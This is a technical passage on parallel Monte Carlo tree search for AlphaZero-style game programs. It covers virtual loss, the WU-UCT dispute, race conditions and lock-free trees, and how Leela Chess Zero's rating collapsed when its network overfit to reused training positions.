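In the chess example, after 101 simulations, A has 70 visits and an average of 0.12, B has 26 visits and an average of 0.08, and C has 5 visits and an average of −0.05. Without virtual loss, A has the highest score, 0.226. The scores don't change until a result comes back, so all four simulations in a batch go to A and collide. With virtual loss, the program chooses as follows.

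| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.220 | 0.159 | A |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.160 | B |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.161 | A |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.162 | A |

Three simulations still go to A, but the penalty also applies at every position below A, so they will probably separate there. The network now has up to four different positions to evaluate.

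A sequential search, however, would have chosen A all four times if every simulation through A had returned A's average of 0.12. B got its visit only because the program counted a loss that didn't happen. The distortion is slight for A, which has 70 visits, but it is larger near the edge of the tree, where moves have few visits. For example, a move with one visit and an average of 0.30 drops to −0.35 while a second simulation is under way.

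The size of the penalty matters a great deal, as shown by the full results of Tian and colleagues, who tested each virtual loss constant in games against the default of 1.

| Constant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

A constant of 0.1 lowers playing strength by about 220 Elo points, roughly as much as halving the number of simulations, presumably because the penalty is too weak to prevent collisions. A constant of 5 lowers it by about 150, probably because it drives simulations away from good moves. A constant of 3 does better than either 2 or 5, so the measurements are likely to be off by at least a few percentage points. The best value should also depend on how many simulations are unfinished at once, so a program with more threads or larger batches may need a different constant.

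### When a zero is not a loss

Lee describes a shortcut for virtual loss in which the program adds one to the visit count on the way down the tree but adds the value only when the evaluation arrives. Until then, the average includes a visit worth 0. Lee calls this a loss, which is correct on the 0 to 1 scale that DeepMind used in its search. On a −1 to 1 scale, 0 is a draw, so a programmer who copies the shortcut into a search on that scale gets a virtual draw.

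A virtual draw still lowers the average in a winning position, though by less than a virtual loss does, and raises it in a losing position. If a move has nine visits, an average of −0.60 and a probability of 0.20, its parent has 25 visits, and c_puct is 1.25, the move's score is −0.475. One unfinished simulation changes that score as follows.

| Treatment of the unfinished simulation | Temporary average | Score |
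|---|---|---|
| Virtual loss (−1) | −0.64 | −0.524 |
| Virtual draw (0) | −0.54 | −0.424 |

When the program is behind, the virtual draw makes the move more attractive, so the next simulation tends to follow the first and collide with it. The program would then waste part of its batches, though it would search normally when ahead. A developer could easily mistake this for a weakness in how the network plays bad positions.

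Outside board games, it may be unclear what counts as a loss. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) deals with a puzzle-like task whose scores have no known limits. It makes the penalty proportional to the size of the move's current average, with a weight that has to be tuned. The penalty then scales with the scores, but a move whose average is zero gets no penalty.

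### Counting the visit but not the result

Leela Chess Zero no longer treats an unfinished simulation as a loss. According to Lc0's guide, the program raises N but leaves Q unchanged, as if the simulation were going to return the current average. The guide calls this an unscored virtual visit. This assumption is more realistic, so the program picks a more sensible set of positions, but it prevents fewer collisions. In the chess example, all four simulations would go to A, as they would in a sequential search whose results matched A's average, and would have to separate further down the tree.

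Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Watch the Unobserved*, developed the same idea for UCT, an older selection rule that has no policy. Their method, WU-UCT, keeps a separate count O of simulations that have started but not finished, and chooses the move with the highest

V + β · sqrt(2 · ln(N_parent + O_parent) / (N + O))

where V is the move's average value and β is a constant that controls exploration. The reasoning is that a program can't know an unfinished simulation's result, but it does know that there will be one. The visit counts can therefore be up to date even though the averages are not. If a move has few visits, O reduces its exploration bonus noticeably and other workers look elsewhere. If it has thousands, O hardly matters, and many workers can study the best move together.

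"Watch the Unobserved" reports tests of WU-UCT on 15 Atari games, with 16 workers, 128 simulations per move and ten runs of each game. By the paper's count, WU-UCT beat the other parallel methods in 12 games. Its scores were on average 49% higher than with the paper's version of virtual loss, 82% higher than with root parallelization and 104% higher than with leaf parallelization. An ordinary sequential search scored higher than WU-UCT in nine games and lower in four, but took about 16 times as long.

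### The dispute over WU-UCT

Yang, Aasawat and Yoshizoe (2020), in *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design*, objected that WU-UCT differs much less from existing methods than Liu and colleagues believed. In the public review of their own paper, Liu and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, no earlier tree-parallel search updated the visit counts before a simulation finished. Yang and colleagues replied that most earlier ones did. They pointed to the source code of four programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fuego, which add the virtual loss before the evaluation. Fuego had used virtual loss since 2008. They suspected that an unclear passage in the original AlphaGo paper caused the misunderstanding.

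The misunderstanding also affected the experiments, because Liu and colleagues used a nonstandard virtual loss for their main comparison.

| Method | Visits while waiting | Average while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Usual virtual loss, −1 to 1 scale | N + t | (N · Q − t) / (N + t) |
| WU-UCT and Lc0's unscored visit | N + t | Q |
| Virtual loss in the main Atari comparison | N | Q − t · r |

In the last row, r is a fixed penalty of 1 or 5, whichever worked better in the game, and it doesn't shrink as a move gets more visits. Liu and colleagues criticise virtual loss because it keeps workers away from a move even when the search results leave no doubt that the move is best. That criticism is fair for their version, but with the usual formula, one unfinished simulation lowers the Q of a move with 1,000 visits only from 0.12 to about 0.119.

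In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also tested a virtual loss that does shrink as visits accumulate. WU-UCT did better in nine of 12 games, even when they chose the best of three penalty sizes for each game, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the weaker comparison. But the penalties were 1, 2 and 3 points, while average scores ranged from 4 in Tennis to more than 55,000 in Time Pilot. Unless the program rescaled the scores, the same penalty could be drastic in one game and negligible in another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that virtual loss needs tuning for each game and say WU-UCT has the advantage of not needing it.

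Yang and colleagues ran their own comparison on molecule design, where a higher score means a molecule closer to the desired chemical properties. With 256 workers, ordinary virtual loss averaged 11.46 and the WU-UCT formula averaged 10.19. With 1,024 workers, the averages were 11.94 and 10.37. Each average comes from ten runs, and both gaps are a little more than twice their standard error, so the evidence that virtual loss scored higher is decent but not overwhelming. Their virtual loss assumes a reward of 0, although rewards range from −1 to 1. It presumably still worked as a penalty because promising molecules have rewards well above 0.

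Yang and colleagues seem to be right about the facts. Counting unfinished visits was common practice, and the new element in WU-UCT was leaving the average unchanged. The better assumption probably depends on the task. With hundreds of workers, spreading them out may matter more than predicting the results accurately, which would favour virtual loss. No one knows who invented virtual loss. An early paper on parallel search credits a suggestion by Rémi Coulom, who wrote the first Monte Carlo tree search program, but Coulom told Yang and colleagues that it wasn't his idea.

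### Equal evaluations and equal time

How much weaker a parallel search is depends on whether the comparison fixes the number of evaluations or the time. Cazenave writes that the usual batched search, which collects positions with virtual loss and then adds all the results to the tree, is much worse than a sequential search with the same number of evaluations. Given the same time, it makes up for this by doing many more evaluations. He gives no figures for the usual method, but he does for his own, which tries to avoid the loss of strength.

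Cazenave's program keeps two copies of the tree. It uses the first to guess which positions a sequential search will reach next, evaluates them in a batch, and stores the results in a table. It then runs an ordinary sequential search on the second copy, looking up each evaluation in the table. When the search reaches a position that isn't in the table, the program stops and prepares another batch. The final tree is therefore close to what a sequential search would have built. A bad guess wastes an evaluation but doesn't distort the averages in the tree.

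He tried two ways of guessing, virtual loss and what he calls the virtual mean. The virtual mean leaves the average unchanged, as Lc0 does. The opponent was a sequential Go search with 64 evaluations per move, which take about 1.7 seconds by his speed measurements. The table shows the best result for each combination, over 400 games.

| Batches of up to 32 | Method of guessing | Positions evaluated | Positions in the final tree | Network time | Games won |
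|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Virtual loss | about 200 | 24 | 0.3 s | 21% |
| 8 | Virtual mean | about 180 | 42 | 0.3 s | 31% |
| 32 | Virtual loss | about 900 | 158 | 1.0 s | 79% |
| 32 | Virtual mean | about 850 | 612 | 1.0 s | 97% |

With eight batches, the program lost most of its games even though it evaluated about three times as many positions as its opponent. With 32 batches, it won easily and needed less time. When the guess was a virtual loss, only about a sixth of the evaluations ended up in the tree, compared with more than two-thirds for the virtual mean, because virtual loss sent so many simulations to positions that a sequential search would not have visited.

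A program searching in 32 batches with virtual loss won only 29.5% of games against a sequential search with 512 evaluations, even though its batches contained around 900. With the virtual mean and a step that uses leftover evaluations, it won 68%. The sequential opponent would have needed about 13 seconds per move, compared with about one for the batched program. So a good batched search can be worthwhile even when it wastes most of its extra evaluations.

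A batched search may not recover its lost strength even when given equal time. In *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020), Monte Carlo search played the board game Hex against the established program MoHex 2.0 with 1.5 seconds per move, and it won less often as the batch size increased. This result may have little bearing on AlphaZero, since the exploration constant in those tests was zero. The code around the network also ran in Python, and slow code there can use up the time that batching saves.

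The original AlphaGo of 2016 had a single-machine version with 8 GPUs and 48 CPUs, and a distributed version with 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs. Yang and colleagues note that the distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. They propose judging such systems by strength speedup, which is how many times longer the single machine would have to think to become equally strong. For ELF OpenGo, they estimate that at most four times the thinking time is enough for a 77% win rate. If AlphaGo behaved similarly, more than 20 times the hardware added no more strength than four times the thinking time would have. The comparison is rough because the two programs differ. Yang and colleagues also think DeepMind may have cared more about surviving hardware failures than about efficiency.

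On 256 processor cores, their own system found molecules in ten minutes with an average score of 11.46, while a sequential search that ran on one core for 2,560 minutes averaged 11.17. An earlier parallel method scored 8.22 with the same 256 cores. It built a much shallower tree because good results took too long to reach the other workers. But these searches evaluate a position by completing the molecule at random, so visiting the same position twice is less wasteful than it would be in AlphaZero.

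### When virtual loss stops working

Large graphics cards and multi-card machines need batches much bigger than 32, and the usual methods fail at those sizes. In *Gathering larger batches*, Alexander Lyashuk (crem) reported in early 2020 that Lc0 could collect at most about 1,200 positions at a time, when he wanted 10,000 or more. Different kinds of virtual loss and a limit of ten million collisions raised this only to about 1,800.

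If one line of play is much better than the others, parallel simulations keep choosing it, no matter how many are already waiting on it. Lyashuk proposed treating a move as illegal while the network evaluates the position after it, so that the search would have to choose a different move. He had not yet tried this, and he wrote that all his earlier attempts at the problem had failed.

Oren and colleagues instead replace the deterministic rule with a random one. Their search picks each move with a probability that increases with the move's policy probability and estimated value, much as in DeepMind's Gumbel search. Each simulation in a batch draws its path independently, so the workers don't need to share their paths, and a GPU can run both the network and the whole search in parallel.

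Some simulations will still collide, and the program has to avoid counting the same evaluation twice. It merges simulations that reach the same position into one and adds up their weights w. It then increases the visit count by the effective number of independent results,

1 / Σ w²

where the weights sum to 1. Suppose four equally weighted simulations pass through a move and two of them collide. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the program adds 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) ≈ 2.7 visits instead of four. Oren and colleagues report that their search matches or outperforms the usual methods in chess, Go on two board sizes, and several other tasks. It is a different algorithm from AlphaZero's, however, and someone who adopts it gives up on reproducing the published search exactly.

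### Searching the next move early

A program can also start searching for the next move of a game before it has finished searching for the current one. Cheng, Kandemir and Hong, in *Speculative Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, observed that the best move often stops changing long before a search ends. In KataGo, the best move after 800 simulations was still the best after 1,600 in 83.8% of cases. Their program therefore starts searching the position after the likely move when the current search is half finished. This halves the wait for the next move if the guess was right; otherwise, the program discards the early search and starts again from the right position.

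With a probability p of guessing right, the average time per move, as a fraction of the normal time, is

p · 1/2 + (1 − p) · 1

which is 0.58 for p = 0.838. Games finish about 1.7 times as fast, for about 8% more computation. The program can also guess several moves ahead, but then it has to guess from shorter searches and is wrong more often.

Speculation suits a reimplementation because every move still gets its full search, so in principle the games are the same as without it. Even wrong guesses can be useful, because the program caches the network's evaluations and may need them later. With five moves of look-ahead and the cache, Cheng and colleagues produced games up to 5.8 times as fast in 9×9 Go. Much of that gain came from the cache. In the weakest case, adding speculation to a program that already had a cache made it only 1.25 times as fast. In full-size Go with a small network,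 their system reached a given strength 1.9 times as fast as KataGo. Speculation shortens the wait for each game but doesn't reduce the total computation, so it mainly helps people with spare processors.

### What "800 simulations" leaves open

DeepMind's papers clearly state that AlphaZero used 800 simulations per training move, so a reimplementer knows roughly how much search produced each move and training target. The quality of that search also depends on how many simulations ran at once, without using each other's results, which can't be inferred from the total. If simulations run one at a time, the search can react to new evaluations 800 times. In batches of eight it can do so about 100 times, and in batches of 32 only 25 times.

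Programs also differ in what they count, including whether a collision counts as a simulation. When different move orders lead to the same position, a program may reuse the position's evaluation. In one of Cazenave's tests, 4,096 evaluations were enough for 5,234 simulations. Braun's program keeps the relevant part of the tree after each move, so a search can begin with visits from the previous one.

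Parallel search may also change the best values for settings that seem unrelated to it. Cazenave had found that a c_puct of 0.2 was best for his sequential search. When he tuned it again for the batched program with all its improvements, 0.5 was better, and the win rate against a sequential opponent rose from 76% to 83%. A developer who reuses a sequential program's c_puct in a parallel one may therefore underestimate parallel search.

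Braun lists the number of positions searched in parallel next to each result, so readers can consider whether parallelism affected the ratings. The program searched one position at a time at 100 and 1,000 simulations per move, and reached ratings of 2,456 and 2,925. At 10,000 simulations it searched four positions at once and reached 3,114, and at 100,000 it searched 16 at once and reached 3,251. Each tenfold increase in simulations added less than the one before. Diminishing returns are normal in chess, but part of the drop in gains may come from the growing parallelism.

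Readers can't make the same check for AlphaZero from DeepMind's papers. The pseudocode is sequential, while the AlphaGo Zero paper describes parallel threads. An outsider who follows the pseudocode may be running the same search that DeepMind used in its training games, or a slightly better one.

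## Which bugs arise when threads share one search tree?

*Structured Parallel Programming for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Mirsoleimani, Plaat and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes lost efficiency from errors. A simulation that starts before the previous one has finished may choose a worse path, which wastes some effort but leaves the program correct. Running the steps within one simulation out of order, however, makes the algorithm wrong. Threads that share a tree can also corrupt each other's data through a race condition, an error whose outcome depends on the order in which threads read and write shared data.

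### Three race conditions

*A Lock-free Algorithm for Parallel MCTS*, by Mirsoleimani, van den Herik and colleagues, describes three races. One occurs when two threads update the same position. In a hypothetical example, a position has 10 visits and a total score of 6, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, and two threads each return a win. Updating the visit count takes three steps: reading the old number, adding one, and writing the result.

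| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Stored visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | reads 10 | 10 |
| 3 | writes 11 | | 11 |
| 4 | | writes 11 | 11 |

The position should now have 12 visits, a total of 8 and an average of 0.667. If the count misses one visit but the total is right, the average is 8/11 = 0.727. If the total misses one win but the count is right, the average is 7/12 = 0.583. The error is smallest when both miss the same simulation, which gives 7/11 = 0.636, as if that simulation had never run. These errors stay in the tree, but they matter less as visits accumulate. At 1,000 visits, one missing visit changes an average of 0.6 by about 0.0006.

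Another race occurs when one thread reads a position's statistics while another updates them. Suppose a thread is adding one win to the original 6 out of 10 and writes the total before the count. A second thread that reads between the two writes gets 7/10 = 0.70, although the correct average is 0.60 before the update and 7/11 = 0.636 after it. If the program writes the count first, the second thread gets 6/11 = 0.545. The stored numbers end up correct, so at worst one simulation takes the wrong path.

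The remaining race occurs when two threads expand the same new position at once. Each finds no list of moves there and creates one. If the second list replaces the first, any visits that other threads have already recorded in the first are lost, but they remain in the visit counts of the positions above. If the program instead adds the second list to the first, every move appears twice. Each copy collects about half the visits but has the full policy probability, so its exploration bonus is about twice what it should be.

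### What locks cost

The simplest protection is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Akababa, the developer of Chess-Zero, discovered locks after "many hours of hopeless debugging". With locks, his program could run several threads and was at least twice as fast on his machine.

A single lock for the whole tree is safe, but threads spend a lot of time waiting for it. Enzenberger and Müller, in *A Lock-free Multithreaded Monte-Carlo Tree Search Algorithm*, measured the effect in the Go program Fuego on an eight-core machine. Each version played 1,000 games per setting against single-threaded Fuego, with one second per move for both sides. With a single lock, Fuego stopped improving after two threads on the 9×9 board and three on the full-size board.

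These limits follow from simple arithmetic. Fuego evaluated positions by random playouts, which need no lock. The playouts took about 53% of the time on the small board and 69% on the large one, and the rest of the work had to run one thread at a time. The largest possible speedup is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 2.1 on the small board and 1 / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 3.2 on the large one. Giving each position its own lock doesn't necessarily help, because every simulation passes through the root.

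Evaluating AlphaZero's network usually takes far longer than the work in the tree. If the tree work took 5% of the time, a program with a single lock could still run up to 20 times faster than with one thread. Locks are therefore practical for a program with few threads. In Infuehr's *Lockfree parallel MCTS*, a 2022 discussion on TalkChess, the developer of the chess engine Scorpio says that Leela typically uses two or four threads. Scorpio uses up to 640 and avoids locks.

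Faster graphics cards change this balance because the network takes a smaller share of the time. KataGo switched to a search with almost no locks in version 1.9.0. According to the release notes, this could more than double its speed on several high-end cards in the extreme case.

### Updating the tree without locks

Enzenberger and Müller removed the locks from Fuego, preventing only the worst errors and accepting that some updates would go wrong. Each thread builds a list of new moves in its own memory and attaches it to the tree when it is complete. If two threads expand the same position, the later list replaces the earlier one, and the visits recorded in the earlier list are lost. Fuego never deletes positions during a search, so a thread still using the old list doesn't crash.

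Fuego stores the average instead of the total, so a thread never divides a new total by an old count. The average has no meaning until a move has a visit, so Fuego writes the average before the count, and threads ignore the average while the count is zero. KataGo once had a bug that made multithreaded analysis report strange statistics for moves with no visits.

Without locks, Fuego kept improving up to seven threads on both boards. It was slightly weaker with eight, though that may be chance. The method relies on Intel's processors guaranteeing that all threads see one thread's writes in the same order. The ARM chips in phones and recent Macs don't guarantee this. C++ has also changed since then. According to the encyclopedia article *Race condition*, the 2011 standard leaves the behaviour of a program with a data race undefined, so a programmer who copies Fuego's method today can't assume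 that a race will only lose a few updates.

Mirsoleimani and colleagues remove all three races with atomic operations, which read and change a value in one step that no other thread can interrupt. To expand a position, a thread sets a flag to "true" and receives the flag's old value in the same step. Only one thread can receive "false", and that thread creates the list of moves.

For the statistics, they pack the total and the visit count into a single 64-bit number, with the total in the upper half. A total of 6 from 10 visits becomes

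6 · 2³² + 10

and each win adds 2³² + 1. Two wins always give 8 · 2³² + 12, whatever the order, and a thread that reads the number gets a total and a count that belong together.

This could easily cause a silent error in a copy of AlphaZero, because each half holds a whole number. Mirsoleimani and colleagues tested their method on the board game Hex, where every result is a whole number, but a network's value might be 0.12, which the program would round down to 0. The programmer can multiply all values by 10,000 first, but then the total overflows after about 215,000 visits worth 1 each. A training search of 800 simulations is too short to reach that limit, but a match search could reach it within seconds. Lc0 also has to guard against overflow. Its developers restored a limit of four billion visits because overflowing counters caused "very strange behavior", according to the release notes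 collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*.

Mirsoleimani and colleagues compared their tree with one that uses a single lock, running about a million simulations from the empty Hex board. *Structured parallel programming for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Mirsoleimani, 2020) added results for the Xeon Phi, a processor with many simple cores that can each run several threads.

| Machine | Best speedup with one lock | Best speedup without locks |
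|---|---|---|
| 24 ordinary cores | 18 | 23 |
| Xeon Phi, 61 cores | 47 | 83 |

A higher speedup doesn't always make a stronger player. When Mirsoleimani and colleagues set the exploration constant to zero, the speedup on the 24-core machine rose to 34. The sequential search built a narrow tree about 56 moves deep, while the parallel search's tree was only about 25 deep, so each parallel simulation passed through fewer moves. With this setting, the shared-tree program failed to beat one that gave each thread a separate tree.

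### Simulations that never finish properly

A program can also lose track of unfinished simulations, even when its threads never interfere with each other. For example, if a simulation ends in a collision, the code may return early and skip the step that removes the virtual loss. The virtual loss then stays in the tree and is counted as a real loss.

In the chess example from earlier, move A had 70 visits and an average of 0.12 on the −1 to 1 scale. Five leftover virtual losses lower its average to (8.4 − 5) / 75 ≈ 0.045. This drops A's PUCT score from the highest of the three moves to the lowest. The bug mainly penalizes good moves, because the best move attracts the most simulations and so tends to have the most collisions. If the program keeps part of the tree for the next search, the leftover losses also accumulate from move to move.

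The error has a different effect in a program that, like Lc0, raises the visit count during an unfinished simulation but doesn't change the average. If A keeps 20 visits that never produced an evaluation, its share of the visits rises from 69% to 74%. The network then learns to give A a higher probability than the search justified.

Removing an unfinished visit twice can be worse. Many programs store counts as 32-bit numbers that can't be negative, so subtracting one from zero gives 4,294,967,295. The move then seems to have four billion unfinished visits, so it gets almost no exploration bonus and the search may never try it again.

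Batching can also cause a program to assign evaluations to the wrong positions. Suppose it collects four positions, finds the second in its cache, and sends only the other three to the network. If it then matches the three results to the first three positions, the second position gets the third's evaluation, and the third gets the fourth's. These evaluations still look plausible after the program rescales the policy over the legal moves, and all visit counts are correct, so the bug is particularly hard to find.

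### Cases from Lc0 and KataGo

On 24 September 2018, Lc0's developers released a test version with a warning that it sometimes crashed and that they couldn't reproduce the crashes reliably. Crashes seemed more likely with very short thinking times and in positions one to three moves from checkmate. Two days later, according to Lc0's release notes, the developers fixed a "severe" race condition in a feature called out-of-order evaluation.

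This feature gives priority to positions that don't need the network, such as finished games and cached positions. A search close to checkmate reaches many finished games, so the race probably caused at least some of the crashes. The developers had added the feature in the previous version but left it off by default, so the bug may have been there for weeks before the test version turned the feature on for everyone.

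Lc0 also had a bug that could make visit counts too high after collisions. Version 0.20 corrected the counts, though the developers called their fix "pretty hacky" and promised a better one. They didn't name the cause, but an obvious candidate is a shortcut introduced in version 0.19 and described in Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0190 rc1 has been released* (2018). When a simulation hits a collision or a finished game, the program estimates how many of the following simulations would end up in the same place and adds all those visits at once.

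This error may have reached the training data. The project asked volunteers not to generate training games with test versions, but version 0.19.1, which still had the error, was a stable release. That version also introduced DeepMind's search settings, so the error is one more reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Leela's trial of those settings, though nobody has reported how often the counts were wrong or by how much.

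KataGo's developers fixed "several rare memory access and threading bugs" in version 1.9.0, including one that could crash the program. The same version reduced a problem that can be mistaken for a race because it appears only with too many threads. When some threads were already searching all the good moves, the others had to search poor ones. Their bad results lowered the averages until KataGo missed tactics or played very strange moves.

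### Do rare faulty updates weaken a player?

Enzenberger and Müller write that faulty updates are rare and have only a small effect, but they measured playing strength, not the number of faults. A win rate from 1,000 games has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so a loss of 20 or 30 Elo could go unnoticed. The version without locks also ran more simulations in the same time, which would hide a small loss. Their experiment shows that removing the locks helped Fuego overall, but it is weaker evidence that the faults were harmless. They had also switched off virtual loss, so the results can't show what happens when a program fails to remove it.

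Mirsoleimani and colleagues criticise Fuego for accepting faulty results. However, they compared their own method with a lock-protected tree, which is also free of these races, so their experiments don't show how much harm the faults do either.

The risk could be greater when search results become training data. Fuego ran about 11,400 simulations per second on each core on the small board, while AlphaZero runs only 800 for each training move, so each lost visit matters more. But the effect is tiny if the faults are rare. Suppose a move should have 560 of 800 visits and loses 1% of them. Its share drops from 70% to 69.8%, a much smaller change than the noise DeepMind deliberately adds at the root can cause. Random errors of this size should mostly average out over millions of positions.

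Errors that always go in the same direction don't average out. A virtual loss that stays in the tree makes good moves look worse in every game, and the network learns from the result. So I expect bookkeeping errors like this to matter more than the occasional lost update.

Races within a tree can't affect the training data if each self-play game has its own tree and only one thread searches it. OpenSpiel's *alpha zero* documentation describes a Python version, which runs each self-play worker as a separate process, and a C++ version, which uses threads and a shared cache. The cache is an obvious place to look for races. ELF OpenGo's self-play workers used several threads, so a race in its tree could have affected its training games. Any program that batches evaluations can return them to the wrong positions, even if no two threads share a tree.

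### Testing a search that never repeats itself

A race may depend on two threads accessing the same number within a fraction of a microsecond. Rerunning the program, adding log messages or attaching a debugger changes the timing, so the error can disappear when someone tries to find it. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed doesn't affect when the operating system runs each thread.

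If a fault occurs in one search out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 searches will miss it about 90% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, with roughly 1.2 billion searches, would contain about 120,000 faulty ones. That is too few to affect the training targets much, but the developers would notice if each one crashed a worker.

Even a correct parallel search can give different results each time, because the order in which evaluations arrive affects which moves it tries next. The network's output can also vary slightly, and Lc0 has an option to reduce this variation in small batches. Lc0's developers also built a tool that records the network's outputs during a search and replays them, but they warned that replay was unreliable in many cases. Akababa cleared the tree before every move to make bugs easier to reproduce, which discarded the visits that AlphaZero carries over from one move to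 the next.

A programmer can start by running the search with one thread and one position per batch, and comparing its tree with the one built by a simple sequential program. With the noise off and the same network outputs, the two trees should be identical. This test checks the basic algorithm but can't reveal a race. With several threads the trees will differ, so the programmer has to test properties that hold for any order of events.

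One such property is that, in an ordinary tree, a position's visits should equal the visits to all its moves plus one for its own evaluation. A lost update or a replaced list of moves usually breaks this rule. The rule needs exceptions for finished games and for programs that count collisions as visits. It also fails in newer versions of KataGo, where different move orders can lead to one shared position. KataGo therefore reports visits to a position separately from visits through a particular move.

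There should also be no unfinished simulations once all threads have stopped. Leela Chess Zero's developer documentation from 2025 describes a new search that includes unfinished visits in a move's count but not in a position's own count. The program sends each collision to a separate worker that undoes it. The two kinds of count should agree at the end of a search, and any difference points to a visit that the program never completed or undid.

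Programmers can run further checks by replacing the network with a simple function. If the function scores every position as a win for White, every average should be exactly a win for White, except where the search reached the end of a game that White didn't win. A leftover virtual loss or a total that doesn't match its count will show up immediately. To catch evaluations assigned to the wrong position, the function can instead calculate a distinctive value from each board. After the search, the programmer recalculates these values and compares them with the ones in the tree.

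Race detectors such as ThreadSanitizer, which comes with common C++ compilers, detect when threads in a running program use the same memory without coordination. They can report a race even if it did no harm in that run, but only in code that the test executes. They also miss some of the errors described by Mirsoleimani and colleagues. If a programmer makes the total and the visit count atomic separately, the detector reports nothing, yet a thread can still read a total of 7 with a count of 10. A virtual loss that the program fails to remove isn't a race, so only a check of the finished tree will find it.

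## What goes wrong when self-play and training run at the same time?

Self-play workers and the training worker share a replay buffer for days or weeks, whereas search threads share a tree for about a second, so problems with the buffer build up slowly. Even when every part of the program is correct, the network can get worse because training uses positions faster than self-play supplies them, or because the games that reach the buffer are a biased sample.

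A simple calculation shows whether the two sides are in balance. For any period,

uses per position = (training steps × positions per step) / (new games × positions per game)

If training uses each position less than once on average, it skips some positions. If it uses each one far more than once, the network starts to overfit by memorising them. The value output is more at risk than the policy output because all the positions in a game share one result, so the network can learn to match a game to its result without learning to evaluate the position.

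### Leela's rating collapse

In May 2018, Leela Chess Zero's volunteers were producing about 160,000 games a day with an average of 135 positions each, or 21.6 million new positions. The project trained about six networks a day, each for 50,000 steps of 1,024 positions. This used 307.2 million positions a day, so the program trained on each position about 14 times and on each game's result about 1,900 times. According to Leela Chess Zero's account of the episode, it should ideally use each position once or slightly less.

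Leela's self-play rating began to swing and fall with network 253. The developers tried several remedies before they did this calculation.

| Change | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Repair of the fifty-move plane and another empty input plane, around network 271 | Rose for one round of training, then fell |
| Learning rates cut from 0.001 and 0.0005 to 0.0005 and 0.0001 | Helped for a few rounds, then fell |
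| Weight of the value term in the loss cut to 0.25, around network 287 | Rose at once and was still benefiting four rounds later |

The developers also suspected other causes. They had lowered c_puct from 0.85 to 0.6 in an earlier version and had not reversed the change. The shuffle buffer seemed too small, which would put many positions from the same game into one batch. They also changed how training games treated untried moves.

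Cutting the value weight puts less emphasis on fitting the game results relative to the policy targets. This slows the memorising but doesn't supply new games, so the developers regarded it as a temporary workaround.

They concluded, mainly from the timing, that overfitting mattered more than the known bugs. The two planes had been empty since version 0.5, and the decline continued after they were repaired. The rating recovered as soon as the value weight changed. They also cited training curves, the network's evaluations of particular positions, and separate analyses of its two outputs.

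This is good evidence that the value output was overfitting, since a change aimed at that output helped immediately. It is weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed, because the learning rate and the treatment of untried moves had also changed. Some of the recovery could also have been a delayed effect of the repair. At six networks a day, network 287 came less than three days after network 271, so the training data may still have included many games played with the empty planes. The age of the bugs doesn't show how much they contributed either, because Leela had also improved for a long time while training on each position too often.

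A contributor, Error323, proposed going back to an earlier network, matching AlphaZero's sampling rate, and letting the repaired program fill the training window before resuming. He also wanted the project to copy DeepMind's settings as closely as possible, because nobody involved had enough computation to find better ones. On 19 May the developers decided not to go back. Instead, they planned to separate the test games properly from the training games and to start training a new network only after 100,000 to 500,000 new games.

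If each network still trained on 51.2 million positions, each position would be used an average of 3.8 times with 100,000 games and 0.76 times with 500,000. Using each position once on average would take about 380,000 games. Generating 100,000 games would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved, while generating 500,000 would have allowed only one new network every three days.

### Overfitting while the rating rises

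The project's next long run, Test10, had a proper set of test games, which made overfitting easier to see. In July 2018, a contributor pointed out in *Dubslow's analysis of Test 10 problems* that the value error on test games had diverged from the error on training games near the start of the run. Whenever new games arrived, the training error jumped and then fell steeply. A network that had learned to judge positions should predict new games about as well as slightly older ones, so this pattern suggests the network was memorising the training games.

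Test10 nevertheless kept getting stronger for a long time. Dubslow argued that this had hidden the overfitting, as it had in the previous run, until a cut in the learning rate made it worse. The run was using each position about once:

4,096 × 1,250 / (60,000 × 84) = 1.016

Here 84 is the average number of positions in a game, down from 135 in May. The developers had since reduced the rate to 0.762, and Dubslow proposed 0.488. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly the same, so training on every position adds little information over training on every second one.

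The gap between the two errors shows some overfitting, but not that the overfitting caused the loss of strength. Dubslow admits to having favoured lower sampling rates before the analysis. The proposal included a testable prediction that the jumps in the training error would shrink within five to ten networks, but the post doesn't include the outcome.

Two other projects had trouble after lowering the learning rate. In Minigo's fifth run, the network improved dramatically after the cut and then lost almost all of the gain. According to *Results*, the network's value output ended up worse than chance on games held back from training. Tian and colleagues extended ELF OpenGo's training to two million steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, but the model hardly improved and its play was unstable.

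One explanation, from Tian's slides, is that when the learning rate is very low, each new network is almost the same as the last, so their games are similar and the buffer loses variety. The buffer then gains less new information, even if each position is used the same number of times. Tian and colleagues suggest a larger buffer for this stage. Minigo's developers did this in a later run, doubling their buffer to a million games when they made the final cut to the learning rate, but the run was only slightly stronger than earlier ones.

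For Test20, which began in August 2018, Leela Chess Zero planned about 40 networks a day, while Test10 had started with about four. Frequent networks do no harm if each one trains for fewer steps, so the plan did not have to conflict with the advice from May. The run still started badly. The developers first trained a network on random games, and its value error rose sharply when it should have dropped. The volunteers' graphics cards stood idle for more than a day while the developers adjusted the training settings.

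### How many games per training step?

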